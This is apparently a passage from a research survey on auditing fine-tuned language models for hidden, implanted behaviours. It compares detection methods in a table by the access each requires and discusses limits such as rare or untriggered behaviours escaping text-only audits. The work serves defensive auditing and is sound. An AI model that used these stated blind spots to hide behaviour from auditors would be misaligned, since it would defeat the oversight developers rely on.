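*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected behavior by training 3–25% of a model's parameters on it, and finds that this makes the behavior more noticeable in models that already had it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. Training too many parameters removes the distinction, because then any model learns the behavior. The auditor has to name the behavior first, so the method can't find behaviors that nobody suspected.

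### What each method needs, and what an output-only auditor gives up

| Method | Access | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral diffing | Text answers from both models | Changes common enough to appear in the sample |
| Token divergence | The 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities, from both models | Points where the models disagree, mostly in formatting |
| Amplification | Logits from both models at every step | Rare behavior, but not its frequency |
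| Adversarial decoding | Logits from the tuned model and a reference | Tokens too unlikely to appear in normal answers |
| SVD rank truncation | Weights of both models | A single implanted behavior |
| Activation differences | Activations of both models | The subject of narrow training data |
| Introspection adapters | Weights of the tuned model, plus many models tuned from the same base | The model's own description, with many false reports |

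An auditor who sees only text cannot measure small probabilities directly. Detecting that fine-tuning raised one token's probability from 0.1% to 1% takes more than 1,000 sampled answers from each model, but a single reading of the probabilities shows it. The auditor also gets no early warning during training, as in the OLMo experiment, and cannot notice behavior that the prompts never trigger. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might plausibly have revealed the assumption that the user is a woman.

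An auditor limited to text loses less when the behavior is more common. The best text-only tool in AuditBench is about as successful as the introspection adapter, but it requires a service that lets the auditor send raw text instead of chat messages, which many commercial services don't allow.

Some closed models give partial access to their token probabilities. Kempf and colleagues calculated their divergence scores for two Gemini releases from the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Amplification would be less reliable with only these tokens, because a token that fine-tuning has raised from 0.001% to 0.01% may not be among them for either model. A developer auditing its own models can see every token's probability, so it can amplify the difference first and then use ordinary answers to measure whatever it finds.
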